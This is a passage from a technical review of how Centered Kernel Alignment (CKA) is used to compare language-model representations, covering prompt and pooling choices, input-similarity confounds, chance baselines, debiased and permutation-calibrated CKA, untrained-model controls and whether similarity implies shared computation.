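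*Convergence Without Understanding* reports a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer, before the first transformer block, and 0.944 in the middle layers. It attributes the zero to the models' different vocabularies, but the cause may instead be that the study uses only the last token of each prompt. At the embedding layer, prompts that end in the same token usually have the same vector.

If every prompt ends with the same token, such as a colon, the final-token representations before the first block are all identical, and centring reduces them to zero. The score there would be 0 or undefined whatever tokenizer the models use. The earlier comparison of five models used prose passages and found the models most alike at that point.

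### Changing the texts

Wolfram and Schein repeated their layer comparison on several other kinds of text. Film reviews produced roughly the same diagonal structure as the original web texts, but some more unusual inputs did not.

When the researchers used 2,048 random strings of 100 letters, digits and punctuation marks as prompts, the similarity between models remained but the diagonal disappeared. Early and late layers of different models resembled each other regardless of depth, while the middle layers were dissimilar. This happened because early and late layers grouped strings by their last few characters. In the neighbour lists, a string ending in "Uc" generally had neighbours that also ended in "Uc". Last-token pooling may strengthen this effect, since the token that the researchers compare includes the final characters.

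A comparison that uses only web text can miss the effects of instruction tuning. On web text, the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-9B had similar representations at all depths. On prompts from IFEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, their later layers were much less similar. Wolfram and Schein suggest that later layers contribute more to the behavior that instruction tuning targets, but note that the developers may have tuned only those layers.

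When one model received passages from English books and the other received the German translations, only a weak diagonal remained. Scores were lower than within one language, and middle layers matched better than early or late ones. This is the opposite of the result for random strings. Both results would make sense if middle layers depend less on the exact characters and more on what the text means.

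CKA between languages can be higher than the weak diagonal suggests. Zhou and colleagues also compared five larger single-language models from different research groups and found an average CKA of 0.71 on translated sentences, compared with 0.18 after shuffling. The two studies differ in measure, pooling and models, so it is unclear which difference explains the higher scores.

The choice of text also changes which pairs of models look most similar. When Klabunde and colleagues ranked pairs of models on Winogrande and again on HumanEval, the two rankings had an average correlation of 0.34. The correlation between rankings by different measures on Winogrande was 0.35, so changing the dataset reordered the pairs about as much as changing the measure did. For example, when similarity was measured with Orthogonal Procrustes, GPT-J was about as similar to the other models as they were to each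 other on Winogrande, but it stood out as dissimilar on HumanEval.

Some of this reordering is probably real, because the models were trained on different amounts of code. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* provides a larger test with CKA, although it uses vision models, comparing 64 of them across 23 image datasets.

Pairs of vision models with very high or very low average similarity had fairly stable scores across datasets, while pairs in the middle varied more. If language models follow the same pattern, a claim that two of them are unusually similar is safer than a ranking of pairs with middling similarity. Vision models trained without labels or captions gave the most consistent results, which is mildly encouraging because language models also learn mainly from unlabelled data.

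### Changing the context or only the format

As a second control, alongside the scrambled contexts, Hu and colleagues compared the language models with Word2Vec and GloVe. These older methods give each word a single fixed vector based on the words that tend to appear near it.

CKA scores between language models were higher in real contexts than in either control. The reported effect size was a rank correlation above 0.82, so a randomly chosen real-context score would exceed a randomly chosen control score at least 91% of the time. The simple word associations in Word2Vec and GloVe therefore don't account for all of the agreement. CKA with the fixed vectors also depended on the choice of words, and was higher for words from tightly clustered groups.

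Hu and colleagues don't specify whether both models received the same arrangement in the scrambled control. If each model received its own, a row could contain the same word in two different templates, and part of the drop would come from mismatched rows rather than from the loss of a common context.

*Convergence Without Understanding* reports a smaller prompt effect than these, but from a much narrower test. Usama and Chang kept the same reasoning problems and changed only the format. They asked each question directly, added an instruction to reason step by step, or put three worked examples before it. Their main finding, that CKA is higher on harder problems, held in all three formats, with a standard deviation across formats below 4%.

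Centring may explain why the format matters so little. An instruction that appears in every prompt moves all the vectors in roughly the same direction, and centring removes the shared part of that shift. Using different questions changes the distances between prompts, which centring does not affect.

Changing the format of a prompt can affect some results more than rewording it does. The gap in CKA between earlier and later layers was 0.60 with direct questions but 0.52 with step-by-step instructions, a drop of 13%. The type of question had an even larger effect. On mathematics problems the main pattern reversed, with a CKA of 0.76 on hard problems and 0.89 on easy ones. The 4% figure is therefore evidence that the results hold when prompts are reworded, but not that they hold for every set of prompts.

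### When the inputs themselves are similar

Two models can have a high CKA because some inputs are obviously more alike than others. Suppose half of the prompts are code and half are news articles, and two models agree on nothing except this distinction. If it accounts for 20% of the variance in each model, and the remaining 80% lies evenly along 100 directions that are unrelated between the models, then with many prompts

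**CKA = 0.2² / (0.2² + 0.8²/100) = 0.86**

Within the code or the news articles alone, CKA would be close to 0. Debiasing doesn't help, because the models really do agree on the difference between code and news. But mixed inputs don't guarantee a high score. The small LessWrong project mentioned earlier used mixed documents and found a CKA of only about 0.2 between families.

Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, demonstrated the problem with image classifiers. They made two random networks by adding heavy noise to the weights of a trained one. On 20 images, the first layers of the random networks had a CKA of 0.99, higher than the 0.95 between a trained network and a copy trained further on similar images. Images that look alike tend to have similar representations after one layer of almost any network, so CKA can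 be high even between random networks.

Their correction removes the part of each model's Gram matrix that the inputs can explain:

1. Compute a Gram matrix K₀ from the inputs themselves, such as the pixels of the images.
2. For each model's Gram matrix K, find the multiple of K₀ that comes closest to it, and subtract it. The result is K − αK₀, where α = ⟨K, K₀⟩ / ‖K₀‖².
3. Remove the negative eigenvalues that the subtraction can create, and compute CKA between the two corrected matrices.

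Without the eigenvalue step, this is a partial correlation. If c is the CKA between the two models, and a and b are the models' own CKA scores with the inputs, the corrected score is

**(c − ab) / √((1 − a²)(1 − b²))**

For example, suppose two models have a CKA of 0.9 with each other. If each also has a CKA of 0.9 with the inputs, the corrected score is 0.47. If each has a CKA of only 0.5 with the inputs, the corrected score is 0.87.

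In the image example, the correction lowered the random networks' score to 0.43 and the two related networks' score to 0.72, which restored the expected order. Cui and colleagues also tested it on text, using XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual model that they trained further on English, Spanish, Polish or Russian. They expected the model to change more for languages less similar to English. The rank correlation between language similarity and CKA with the original model was −0.36 before the correction and 0.92 after. The improvement is large, but it comes from only four languages and a model that isn't decoder-only.

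The correction works best in early layers. It assumes that input similarity is an additive term in the Gram matrix, an assumption that becomes less plausible as a network transforms its inputs. In the deepest blocks of the image networks, neither version of CKA could distinguish related networks from random ones. Subtracting the previous layer's Gram matrix instead of the input Gram matrix helped in deep layers, but it also removes whatever the network has already computed.

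Applying the correction to language models also requires a definition of input similarity. Images can be compared by their pixel values, but tokens are only labels, so a researcher needs another method, such as counting the words that two prompts share or comparing their GloVe vectors. A crude definition leaves some of the effect of input similarity in the scores, while one that captures meaning too well could remove the agreement between models that the study is meant to measure. Corrected scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same definition.

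### What a study should report

For another researcher to compare a CKA score with their own, a study should report at least the following:

- **Texts:** their source, number, length and language, the exact prompt template, and whether they mix kinds such as code and prose.
- **Rows:** whether each row is a prompt, a word or a token, and how the study pooled the vectors. It should also specify whether an average includes special tokens that mark the start of a text. If such a token has a very large vector, its contribution to the average shrinks as the text gets longer, so the average partly records length.
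- **Tokenizers:** which ones the models use and how they split numbers. Baeumel and colleagues surveyed 120 papers on numerical reasoning and found that only about 10% reported this, while 69% compared models with different number tokenization without mentioning it.
- **Layers:** their relative depths, and whether the researchers chose them in advance or picked the best match.
- **Calculation:** the kernel, whether the estimator is debiased, and any clipping, removal of large coordinates or correction for input similarity.
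- **Shuffled control:** the score with mismatched pairs and the same pooling. Wang and colleagues warn that averaging can affect alignment even between unrelated representations.
- **A second set of texts:** the same comparison on a clearly different kind of input, especially if the study ranks models by similarity.

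## What score would unrelated or untrained models get?

Ordinary CKA gives unrelated representations a score above zero. With 200 prompts, chance can easily produce a score of 0.25, and the exact value depends on the layers being compared. Debiased CKA and permutation calibration both correct for this. Untrained models need a separate control, because two of them can score above 0.8 on the same text. Permutation calibration can't distinguish this agreement from learned agreement, because shuffling the prompts destroys both.

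### Why the chance score isn't zero

If a researcher pairs two models' prompts at random, row 17 might be a recipe in one matrix and a court ruling in the other, and the models' Gram matrices will be unrelated. Their diagonals add a positive amount to the overlap under any pairing, because each diagonal entry is the inner product of a vector with itself, which is never negative.

The average overlap over all possible shuffles is easy to work out. Centring makes every row of a Gram matrix sum to zero. If tr(L) is the sum of L's diagonal, the average shuffled version of L has tr(L)/n in each diagonal cell and −tr(L)/(n(n − 1)) in every other cell. The overlap of this table with K is tr(K) tr(L)/(n − 1), and with 200 prompts 99.5% of it comes from the diagonals. Dividing by the sizes of the two tables gives

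**expected CKA = √(PR_A × PR_B) / (n − 1)**, where **PR = tr(K)² / ‖K‖²**

PR is the participation ratio, the estimate of effective dimension introduced earlier, written here in terms of the Gram matrix. If the variance is spread evenly over m axes, PR is m. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because one axis has most of the variance. Shi and colleagues give the formula for the expected score and note that statisticians already knew it for the RV coefficient, which is the same quantity as linear CKA.

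Two layers that each have an effective dimension of 50 have an expected score of 50/199, or about 0.25, on 200 randomly paired prompts. On 2,000 prompts, the expected score is 50/1,999, or about 0.025. In practice the drop is a little smaller, because the measured effective dimension tends to rise with the number of prompts.

The four-prompt example from the start shows the same effect by hand. Model B separates two of the prompts and puts the other two on the same point, so shuffling only changes which two it separates:

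| Prompts that B separates | Share of shuffles | CKA | Debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, or 3 and 4 | 1/3 | 0.707 | 1 |
| One from each of these pairs | 2/3 | 0.354 | −0.5 |
| Average | | 0.471 | 0 |

The effective dimensions are 2 and 1, so the formula also gives √2/3 = 0.471. A third of all shuffles score as high as the original pairing, so with four prompts, a score of 0.707 is no evidence that the models match.

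A published score has the same problem. In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang report an average CKA of 0.912 on the five problems that all 14 models solved. Five centred vectors span at most four dimensions. If the effective dimension was 3.6 in both models, random pairing would give 0.9. Usama and Chang caution that five problems is a small sample.

Larger samples don't always make the chance score negligible. Shi and colleagues ran OpenLLaMA models on 1,024 image captions and found that the layer with the most spread-out variance had an effective dimension of 202 in the 3B model and 261 in the 13B model. Two layers with an effective dimension of 261 would score 0.26 by chance. If one huge coordinate holds nearly all the variance in both layers, the chance score is only about 0.001. No single cutoff for a "high" CKA therefore works for every pair of layers.

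Gröger and colleagues describe this as a width effect because wider layers can spread their variance over more directions. When they compared matrices of independent random numbers, ordinary CKA approached 0.8 for the widest ones. But a wide layer has a high baseline only if it spreads its variance over many directions, so effective dimension is a better guide to the baseline than width.

### Debiased CKA

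Debiased CKA removes the baseline by leaving out the diagonals. The calculation sets the diagonal of each Gram matrix to zero and then adjusts the centring for the missing entries. If kᵢ and lᵢ are the row sums of the altered tables, and S_K and S_L are their totals, the debiased overlap is

**h(K, L) = [Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ + S_K S_L / ((n − 1)(n − 2)) − 2 Σ kᵢlᵢ / (n − 2)] / (n(n − 3))**

The score is then h(K, L) / √(h(K, K) × h(L, L)). Under random pairing, it averages exactly zero, whatever the effective dimensions. Individual shuffles vary around zero by about √(2/(n(n − 3))), so small negative scores are normal. This variation is 0.007 for 200 prompts and 0.0007 for 2,000.

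Debiasing corrects the average score but can't make up for too few prompts. In the four-prompt example, a third of the shuffles have a debiased score of 1, the same as the original pairing.

The chance baseline doesn't explain why some studies report a CKA of about 0.2 between model families and others report more than 0.7, because studies in both groups used debiased CKA.

### The best of many layer pairs

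Reporting only the highest score in a layer-similarity matrix can inflate the result further. Comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Gemma-2-9B gives 1,344 layer pairs. If the scores were independent random draws from a bell curve, the highest would be about 3.3 standard deviations above the average. For two 80-layer models, with 6,400 pairs, it would be about 3.7. Neighbouring layers resemble each other, so the effective number of draws is smaller than the number of pairs.

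This kind of luck adds very little to CKA on a thousand or more inputs. With 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation under shuffling is about 0.001, so even 3.7 standard deviations is only about 0.005. The bigger problem with ordinary CKA is that layers have different baselines. A search for the highest score will favour layers with a high effective dimension, whether or not they represent the text similarly.

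A maximum can also mislead when the similarity is real, because it describes only the best-matching pair of layers. For Llama-1B and Pythia-1.4B, *Tested activation similarities across different LLM families* reports a highest debiased CKA of 0.208, but the average over layer pairs, which describes the models as a whole, is 0.053.

### Permutation calibration

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure with a known maximum. For the highest score in a layer-similarity matrix, it goes as follows:

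1. Compute the whole matrix and record its highest score.
2. Shuffle the prompts of one model, using the same new order at every layer.
3. Recompute the matrix and record its highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, preferably at least 200 times.
5. Sort the observed score together with the shuffled ones. With 200 shuffles and a 5% significance level, the threshold τ is the 191st of the 201 values, counting from the lowest.
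6. Rescale the observed score to (score − τ)/(1 − τ), and set it to 0 if it is below τ.

The steps for a single pair of layers are the same, except that there is no search. Suppose two layers score 0.40 on 200 prompts and both have an effective dimension of 50. The shuffled scores would average 0.25 and the threshold might be 0.26, so the calibrated score would be (0.40 − 0.26)/(1 − 0.26), or about 0.19.

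Using the same shuffled order for all layers in step 2 preserves the resemblance between neighbouring layers. Chance then inflates the shuffled maxima about as much as the real one. Calibrating each layer pair separately and then taking the maximum doesn't fully correct for chance, because the maximum still favours pairs that scored high by chance.

The division in step 6 is there because chance also inflates scores between models that do have something in common. Gröger and colleagues prove this for two representations built from a shared signal and independent noise. As the width grows with the number of inputs fixed, CKA approaches 1 however weak the signal is. If both models spread their variance evenly over D directions, and c is the CKA they would have with unlimited inputs, a rough calculation gives

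**measured CKA ≈ (c + D/n) / (1 + D/n)**

With c = 0.25 and as many directions as inputs, the measured score is about 0.625. Shuffled scores would average 0.5, so calibrating against that average gives (0.625 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.25, which equals c. The actual threshold is slightly above the average, so calibrated scores tend to be too low. In simulations, calibrated CKA closely matched debiased CKA.

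Calibrating CKA takes little compute, because a shuffle only reorders the rows and columns of an existing Gram matrix. On an older graphics card, 200 shuffles took about 20 milliseconds per pair of layers.

The method assumes that prompts are interchangeable. When the inputs come in groups, Gröger and colleagues recommend restricted shuffles. In the earlier example of half code and half news, an unrestricted shuffle would mix the two, and the score of 0.86 would still look high by comparison. Shuffling only within code and within news would give shuffled scores of about 0.86 as well, so the calibrated score would be close to zero. That is the right answer if the question is whether the models agree on anything beyond the difference between code and news.

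### Global and local similarity after calibration

So far, researchers have mainly used the method to re-examine the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Gröger and colleagues repeated Huh and colleagues' comparison between language and vision models. They paired 12 language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families with 17 vision models, making 204 pairs, and took each pair's highest score over all layers. They then measured how strongly these scores correlated with the language models' capability, ranked by how well the models predict text.

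| Measure | Correlation before calibration | Correlation after |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a kernel that falls off with distance | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Orthogonal Procrustes (48 pairs) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual k-NN overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual k-NN overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The measures that depend on all distances lost about half or more of their correlation, while neighbour overlap kept nearly all of it. All 204 pairs were still significantly more similar than chance by both CKA and neighbour overlap, but most of the CKA evidence that similarity increases with capability disappeared.

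The formulas predict the neighbour result. The expected overlap of two random neighbour lists is k/(n − 1), whatever the effective dimension, so calibration subtracts nearly the same small amount from every pair and can't change the trend much.

Gröger and colleagues base their narrower Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis on these results. It holds that networks trained on different data, modalities and objectives are "converging to shared local neighborhood relationships". They limit the hypothesis to which inputs are neighbours, and exclude how close those neighbours are, because CKA with a very narrow kernel, which depends on the exact distances between close inputs, showed no alignment after calibration.

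The table doesn't quite show that global convergence is absent, because a correlation of 0.45 is smaller than 0.86 but still positive. Calibration should hardly affect debiased CKA, whose chance baseline is already zero for every pair of layers, yet its correlation fell from 0.65 to −0.01. When Shi and colleagues calibrated debiased CKA in four model families, its trends moved by no more than 0.06. The chance baseline is therefore unlikely to explain the drop.

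### Trends that calibration reverses

In October 2026, Shi and colleagues argued that calibrating a maximum over layers could explain why the CKA trend disappears. The threshold for the maximum closely follows the largest chance baseline of any layer pair. If that baseline grows faster with model size than the observed maximum does, the calibrated score will fall even as the uncalibrated score rises.

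They tested this on four families of language models, comparing each with 17 vision models. The trend in the table is the rank correlation between score and language-model size, averaged over the vision models.

| Family | Sizes | Highest CKA, before | Highest CKA, calibrated | Mid-depth, calibrated | Last layer, calibrated | Highest debiased CKA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.56B to 7.1B | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.83 |
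| LLaMA-1 | 7B to 30B | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 | −0.38 |
| OpenLLaMA | 3B to 13B | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.38 |
| Pythia | 70M to 6.9B | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.90 |

In LLaMA-1, the highest score rose by 0.014 from the 7B to the 30B model, but the threshold rose by 0.033, so calibration turned an upward trend into a downward one. In Pythia, the score rose by 0.024 with each doubling of parameters and the threshold by only 0.006, so the upward trend remained after calibration. Shi and colleagues had wrongly predicted that the trend would weaken noticeably in Pythia too. Their account of the threshold held up well, since they could forecast it from the effective dimensions of the individual models without comparing any models.

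For BLOOMZ, layers that had nothing to do with the reported score raised the threshold. The highest scores mostly came from the last tenth of the language model, while the largest chance baseline was usually in the first two layers. When the researchers searched only the second half of each language model and subtracted the average shuffled score, the trend returned to 0.89.

This explanation doesn't work for LLaMA-1, where the highest scores and the largest baselines are both in late layers. Restricting the search to the second half left the trend at −0.85. Debiased CKA, which has no baseline to correct, also gave a negative trend of −0.38 for the best layer pair. The original upward trend in LLaMA-1 therefore seems to have come largely from growing effective dimensions, as Gröger and colleagues' account suggests.

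The main evidence for leaving the question of global convergence open comes from fixed layers, where calibrated CKA increased with size in all four families at both mid-depth and the last layer. But LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA have only three sizes each, so even a perfect ordering could happen by chance one time in six. The result also depends on the researchers' choice to follow Huh and colleagues in clipping extreme activations before scaling every vector to the same length. Without the clipping, the mid-depth trend in BLOOMZ reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. Because both measures reversed so sharply, a trend in either one within a single family is weak evidence.

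### From vision models to pairs of language models

Both studies compare language models with vision models, so neither shows whether language models become more similar to each other as they grow. The chance baseline also applies to comparisons between language models, because the formula uses only the two Gram matrices and the number of inputs. Effective dimension often increases with model size, so ordinary CKA between language models could also rise with size because of the baseline alone. A study that reports such a trend should repeat the measurement with debiased CKA at fixed layers. Murphy and Brostow used debiased scores, so this baseline doesn't explain the small effect of size they found.

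The baseline matters less for judging whether two language models are similar at all than it does in the BLOOMZ comparisons. There, the highest CKA averaged 0.34 to 0.38 and the threshold 0.14 to 0.18, so chance accounts for a large part of the score. Correcting for a threshold of 0.18 would lower a score of 0.80 between two language models only to 0.76. The baseline becomes important again when there are few inputs. Hu and colleagues used 100 passages per word, so layers with an effective dimension of 20 would score 0.20 by chance, which justifies their use of both debiasing and calibration.

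The Aristotelian hypothesis needs a separate test on language models. Shi and colleagues measured neighbour overlap between Pythia-410M models trained from different random starting weights, and the overlap stayed almost constant as the number of inputs grew from 256 to 16,384. This result is useful for choosing a sample size, but it is not evidence about larger or more capable models.

Two language models can also score above the shuffled threshold more easily than a vision model and a language model, which receive a picture and its caption. The two language models receive the same words, so they could agree on which prompts are similar just because some prompts share more words than others.

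### Untrained models

To test for this kind of agreement, researchers can compute CKA on the same prompts for untrained models, which have the same architectures as the trained ones but random initial weights. Usama and Chang did this for 14 models and 800 reasoning problems. The average CKA was 0.864 between untrained models and 0.612 between trained ones. Neighbour overlap was also higher between untrained models, at 0.592 compared with 0.435. They conclude that much of the similarity comes from the models' shared architecture, and that training makes their representations less similar.

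Shuffling can't detect the similarity that untrained networks get from their inputs. A network with random weights still computes a fixed function of its input, so it tends to give similar vectors to prompts that share many words. A second random network tends to put the same prompts close together, so the two networks agree when they receive matching prompts. Shuffling the prompts of one network removes this agreement, so the shuffled scores don't include it. If the threshold were 0.05, an untrained score of 0.864 would still be 0.857 after calibration. Debiasing would also leave the score high, because the agreement comes from the matching prompts.

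In a simulation that seems to contradict this, Gröger and colleagues passed the same random inputs through two unrelated random networks, and calibrated CKA stayed at zero however wide the networks were. This is probably because the inputs were vectors of independent random numbers. When such vectors have enough coordinates, they are all about equally far apart, so the networks have almost no pattern of similarity to preserve. Prompts have a lot of structure, including shared words and formats. Similar structure in images produced the high scores that Cui and colleagues found between randomised classifiers.

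The untrained models' score of 0.864 may reflect the prompts as much as the architecture. The 800 problems come in equal numbers from four benchmarks, which cover school mathematics, science questions, common misconceptions and everyday situations to complete. The benchmarks differ in wording and length, so two untrained networks could score high mostly because both separate the problems by benchmark. Computing the score within each benchmark would show how much similarity remains. The untrained models could also be compared with a simple table of the words the problems share. If the table matched an untrained transformer as well as another untrained transformer did, there would be little left for the shared architecture to explain.

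### Why 0.612 is lower than the other trained scores

The trained score in this control is much lower than most of the others in the same paper:

| Trained models compared on | CKA |
|---|---|
| 201 hard problems | 0.897 |
| 224 easy problems | 0.830 |
| Middle layers | 0.944 |
| Deep layers | 0.917 |
| Layers before the split described below | 0.875 |
| Layers after the split | 0.274 |
| All 800 problems, in the comparison with untrained models | 0.612 |

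The number of problems can't plausibly explain the difference. Ordinary CKA has a higher baseline with about 200 problems than with 800, but under the rough formula above, this effect could lower the score from 0.86 to 0.61 only if the models spread their variance over more than 1,100 directions and had a true CKA of about 0.05. Usama and Chang also found that their scores changed little on smaller subsets of the problems.

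The choice of layers is a better explanation. Usama and Chang split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier can predict, better than chance, whether the model will answer correctly. If 56% of the layers came before the split, averaging over all layers would give 0.612. The score could also be an average over the three depths that the paper reports for its baselines (the embedding layer, at 0.000, and the middle and deep layers), which gives 0.620. The paper doesn't specify which layers went into 0.612, and its scores of 0.917 for deep layers and 0.274 after the split are hard to reconcile with each other.

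The choice of layers could reverse the conclusion. Trained models score 0.944 in the middle layers, which is higher than the untrained average of 0.864. If untrained models also score about 0.864 in the middle layers, training makes representations there more similar. The claim that training makes models less similar would then hold only for other layers, perhaps the later ones.

Extreme coordinates could also have lowered the trained score, since random starting weights are less likely to produce them. The neighbour overlaps make it less likely that this explains the whole difference, since they are less sensitive to a few large values and differ in the same direction. Still, the control would be much more informative if it compared trained and untrained scores at each relative depth, using debiased CKA with and without the extreme coordinates.

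## Does a high score mean that two models compute the same way?

A high CKA score is not good evidence that two models compute the same way. It means that they arrange a set of inputs similarly at the layers compared, but their later layers can use that arrangement differently. A low score doesn't show that they compute differently either, because one model can continue a computation that the other began even when their CKA is near zero. A better test is whether something taken from one model, such as a classifier or an activation, works in the other.

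### Why similarity and function can separate

Usama and Chang cite a proof by Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) that the similarity of two networks' representations can be independent of the similarity of their outputs on the same inputs. The proof covers deep linear networks, in which each layer only multiplies its input by a matrix. Two such networks can have similar representations but different outputs, or the reverse.

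Two networks can have identical representations and unrelated outputs. Suppose both have model A's representation from the four-prompt example, so their CKA is 1. If one outputs the first coordinate and the other outputs the second, their outputs are 1, −1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1, −1, which are uncorrelated.

Two networks can also have identical outputs but dissimilar representations. Stretching a layer's representation along some directions can lower CKA, but the next layer can undo the stretch exactly, which leaves the output unchanged.

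*The Geometry of Updates* describes a practical case in which models have the same representations but different functions. It considers sets of scientific strings, such as chemical formulas and protein sequences, that share a tokenizer but have different prediction targets. Two models can represent the strings identically even though training would change their output layers in orthogonal directions. CKA therefore can't identify which set of strings would help a model learn another set.

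*Do Foundation Models Know Geometry?* (2026) reports the opposite case, in which vision models performed alike without having similar representations. It tested how well simple predictors could recover physical measurements from the representations of eight models. Across the 28 pairs of models, CKA had no detectable correlation with the difference in accuracy (ρ = 0.03). Two models with a CKA of only 0.412 differed by 0.008 in the share of variance explained, while two with a CKA of 0.881 differed by 0.033. Equal accuracy is a weak kind of functional similarity, however, because equally accurate models can make different mistakes.

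### Higher scores on harder problems

Usama and Chang tested whether the similarity of models' representations is linked to their success on reasoning problems. They used 16 instruction-tuned models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, and the same 800 problems as in their comparison with untrained models. For each problem, they counted how many of the 14 smaller models answered correctly, then classed the 201 problems that at most four models solved as hard and the 224 that at least ten solved as easy. They computed ordinary linear CKA on the last token of the prompt, before any model had begun its answer.

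Mean CKA over the 91 pairs was higher on hard problems (0.897) than on easy ones (0.830). If similar representations reflected a shared way of solving problems, CKA should be highest where the models succeed. Neighbour overlap was also higher on hard problems (0.645) than on easy ones (0.584). When Usama and Chang extended the analysis to Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B, CKA was 0.901 on hard problems and 0.839 on easy ones. It was also higher on problems where two models gave different answers (0.951) than on those where they gave the same answer (0.906).

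The pattern depends heavily on the type of problem:

| Problems | CKA on hard problems minus CKA on easy ones |
|---|---|
| Science (ARC-Challenge) | +0.110 |
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | +0.084 |
| Everyday situations (HellaSwag) | +0.007 |
| Mathematics (GSM8K) | −0.122 |
| All four together | +0.067 |

The four separate gaps average 0.02, less than a third of the gap for all problems together. Much of the overall gap may therefore come from the mix of benchmarks in each group. As in the earlier example of code and news articles, two models can get a high CKA just because both separate one kind of problem from another. *Dogs aren't Cars* reports the same effect in vision models when the images span many categories. If the hard group has a more varied mix of benchmarks than the easy group, it could have a higher CKA even if difficulty had no effect. Drawing equal numbers of hard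 and easy problems from each benchmark would test this.

Chance inflation is less likely to explain the overall gap. Ordinary CKA on about 200 problems has a chance baseline, but the two groups are nearly the same size. Under the rough formula from the previous section, the same underlying similarity could produce scores of 0.897 and 0.830 only if the models' effective dimension were much higher on hard problems, for example 160 compared with 20. For neighbour overlap, the chance baseline differs by at most 0.005 between the groups, far less than the observed gap of 0.061.

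Chance is a more serious concern within a single benchmark, where the hard and easy groups average about 50 problems each and may differ greatly in size. If two layers have an effective dimension of 20, random pairing would give a CKA of 0.41 on 50 problems but 0.20 on 100. A difference in group size could therefore create or reverse a gap in CKA between the groups. Debiased CKA would remove this problem.

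Usama and Chang repeated the comparison on four base models to check whether instruction tuning was responsible. CKA was 0.962 on the 173 problems that none of the four solved and 0.827 on the 100 that all of them solved. The difference is 0.135, but the paper reports 0.117. Averaging the two hardest and the two easiest of the five groups would give 0.118, so the reported figure may come from wider groups. The pattern does not depend on instruction tuning. Chance would tend to raise the score of the easy group, which is smaller, so it can't easily explain this gap either. But four models give only six pairs, and the mix of benchmarks could still contribute to the gap.

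The proposed mechanism is that hard problems make attention more diffuse. Each attention head gives every earlier token a weight, and the entropy of these weights is higher when the head spreads them more evenly. In six models, entropy tended to be higher on problems that fewer models solved, with correlations between −0.41 and −0.48. A head that averages over many tokens might depend less on what a particular model has learned, which would make the models more alike.

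Prompt length could more simply explain at least part of this correlation. The highest possible entropy is the natural logarithm of the number of tokens, so it rises from 3.9 for 50 tokens to 5.3 for 200. If harder problems tend to be longer, their entropy could be higher even if the heads focused equally well. Usama and Chang acknowledge that their evidence for the mechanism is only correlational.

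They suggest that mathematics is an exception because arithmetic has few correct methods, so successful models have to use similar ones. Science and common-sense questions might allow a wider variety of methods. This explanation came after the result, but it can be tested. If it is correct, formal logic should show the same pattern as mathematics.

A smaller experiment gives clearer evidence that models can be similar without succeeding at their tasks. *Cross-Architecture CKA Reveals Where Sequence Models Converge and Diverge*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, compares two-layer transformers with two kinds of recurrent network, LSTMs and GRUs. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and keep a state that they update at each step. All the networks had similar capacity and trained on the same five artificial tasks, including modular arithmetic, formal languages and the retrieval of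 stored associations. The paper averages scores over eight random starting points and uses comparisons between networks of the same design as a baseline.

CKA between networks of different designs remained moderate even when all the networks performed near chance. The networks couldn't have shared a successful method for the task, so the similarity must have had another source, such as the structure of the inputs or a shared but inadequate shortcut. CKA was still somewhat informative. On a task with nested brackets, a normalised index of convergence was 0.90 between the two recurrent designs but 0.55 to 0.68 between recurrent networks and transformers. The transformers also learned the tasks less well, so the lower index could reflect a difference in success as well as in design.

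### A decision layer chosen by a classifier

*Convergence Without Understanding* also reports that CKA falls from 0.875 in the layers before a model's "decision" to 0.274 in the layers after it. The drop is larger than 0.40 in 89 of the 91 pairs. Usama and Chang conclude that models encode their inputs in similar ways but produce their answers differently.

The result depends on the method used to locate the decision. The split comes at the first layer where a simple classifier, or probe, can predict the model's success better than chance. But a probe can predict success without detecting any decision. If a model solves most science questions and few mathematics problems, a probe that only identifies the benchmark will beat chance. The split could therefore mark the layer where a probe can first identify the type of problem.

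The split can also fall at a different relative depth in each model. Comparing the layers after the split might then pair layers that don't correspond, which would lower CKA. Testing a probe at every layer adds noise, because the first success may be due to chance. Comparing the models at fixed relative depths would avoid both problems.

Even a real drop in similarity in late layers could reflect a difference in style rather than in reasoning. Near the output, the last token's vector encodes the prediction of the reply's first token. One instruction-tuned model may start almost every reply with the same stock phrase, while another starts with the answer itself, and their final representations could differ as a result.

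Other studies don't find the same collapse. In the word comparisons by Hu and colleagues, CKA dropped only modestly near the final layers. Zhou and colleagues compared models of 125 to 160 million parameters that had the same width and depth but different tokenizers, training data and training procedures. CKA was high at the start and end and lower in the middle, for both an English pair and a Chinese pair. The inputs and pooling differ between these studies, so the results don't directly refute the collapse, but they make it unlikely that late divergence is a general rule.

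### Removing the shared signal

Usama and Chang tested whether models use the information they share. They trained a probe to predict one model's success from its representations, then used it to do the same for another model. The probe was right 66% of the time, compared with 55% with shuffled labels.

A better baseline is 62.9%, the accuracy of always guessing the more common outcome for each model. The probe beats this by only about three percentage points, and recognising the benchmark could explain that difference. The paper also doesn't specify how a probe with one weight per coordinate can work on a model of a different width. The evidence for a shared correctness signal is therefore weak.

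The researchers then removed the directions that the probe used from a model's activations and counted how many answers changed. On the five problems that all 14 models had solved, 1.5% of answers changed, or about one of 70 answers if the test covered all 14 models. A larger test used problems that at least ten models had solved, with 60 to 100 problems for each of eight models. Between 3% and 7% of answers changed, with a mean of 5.5%.

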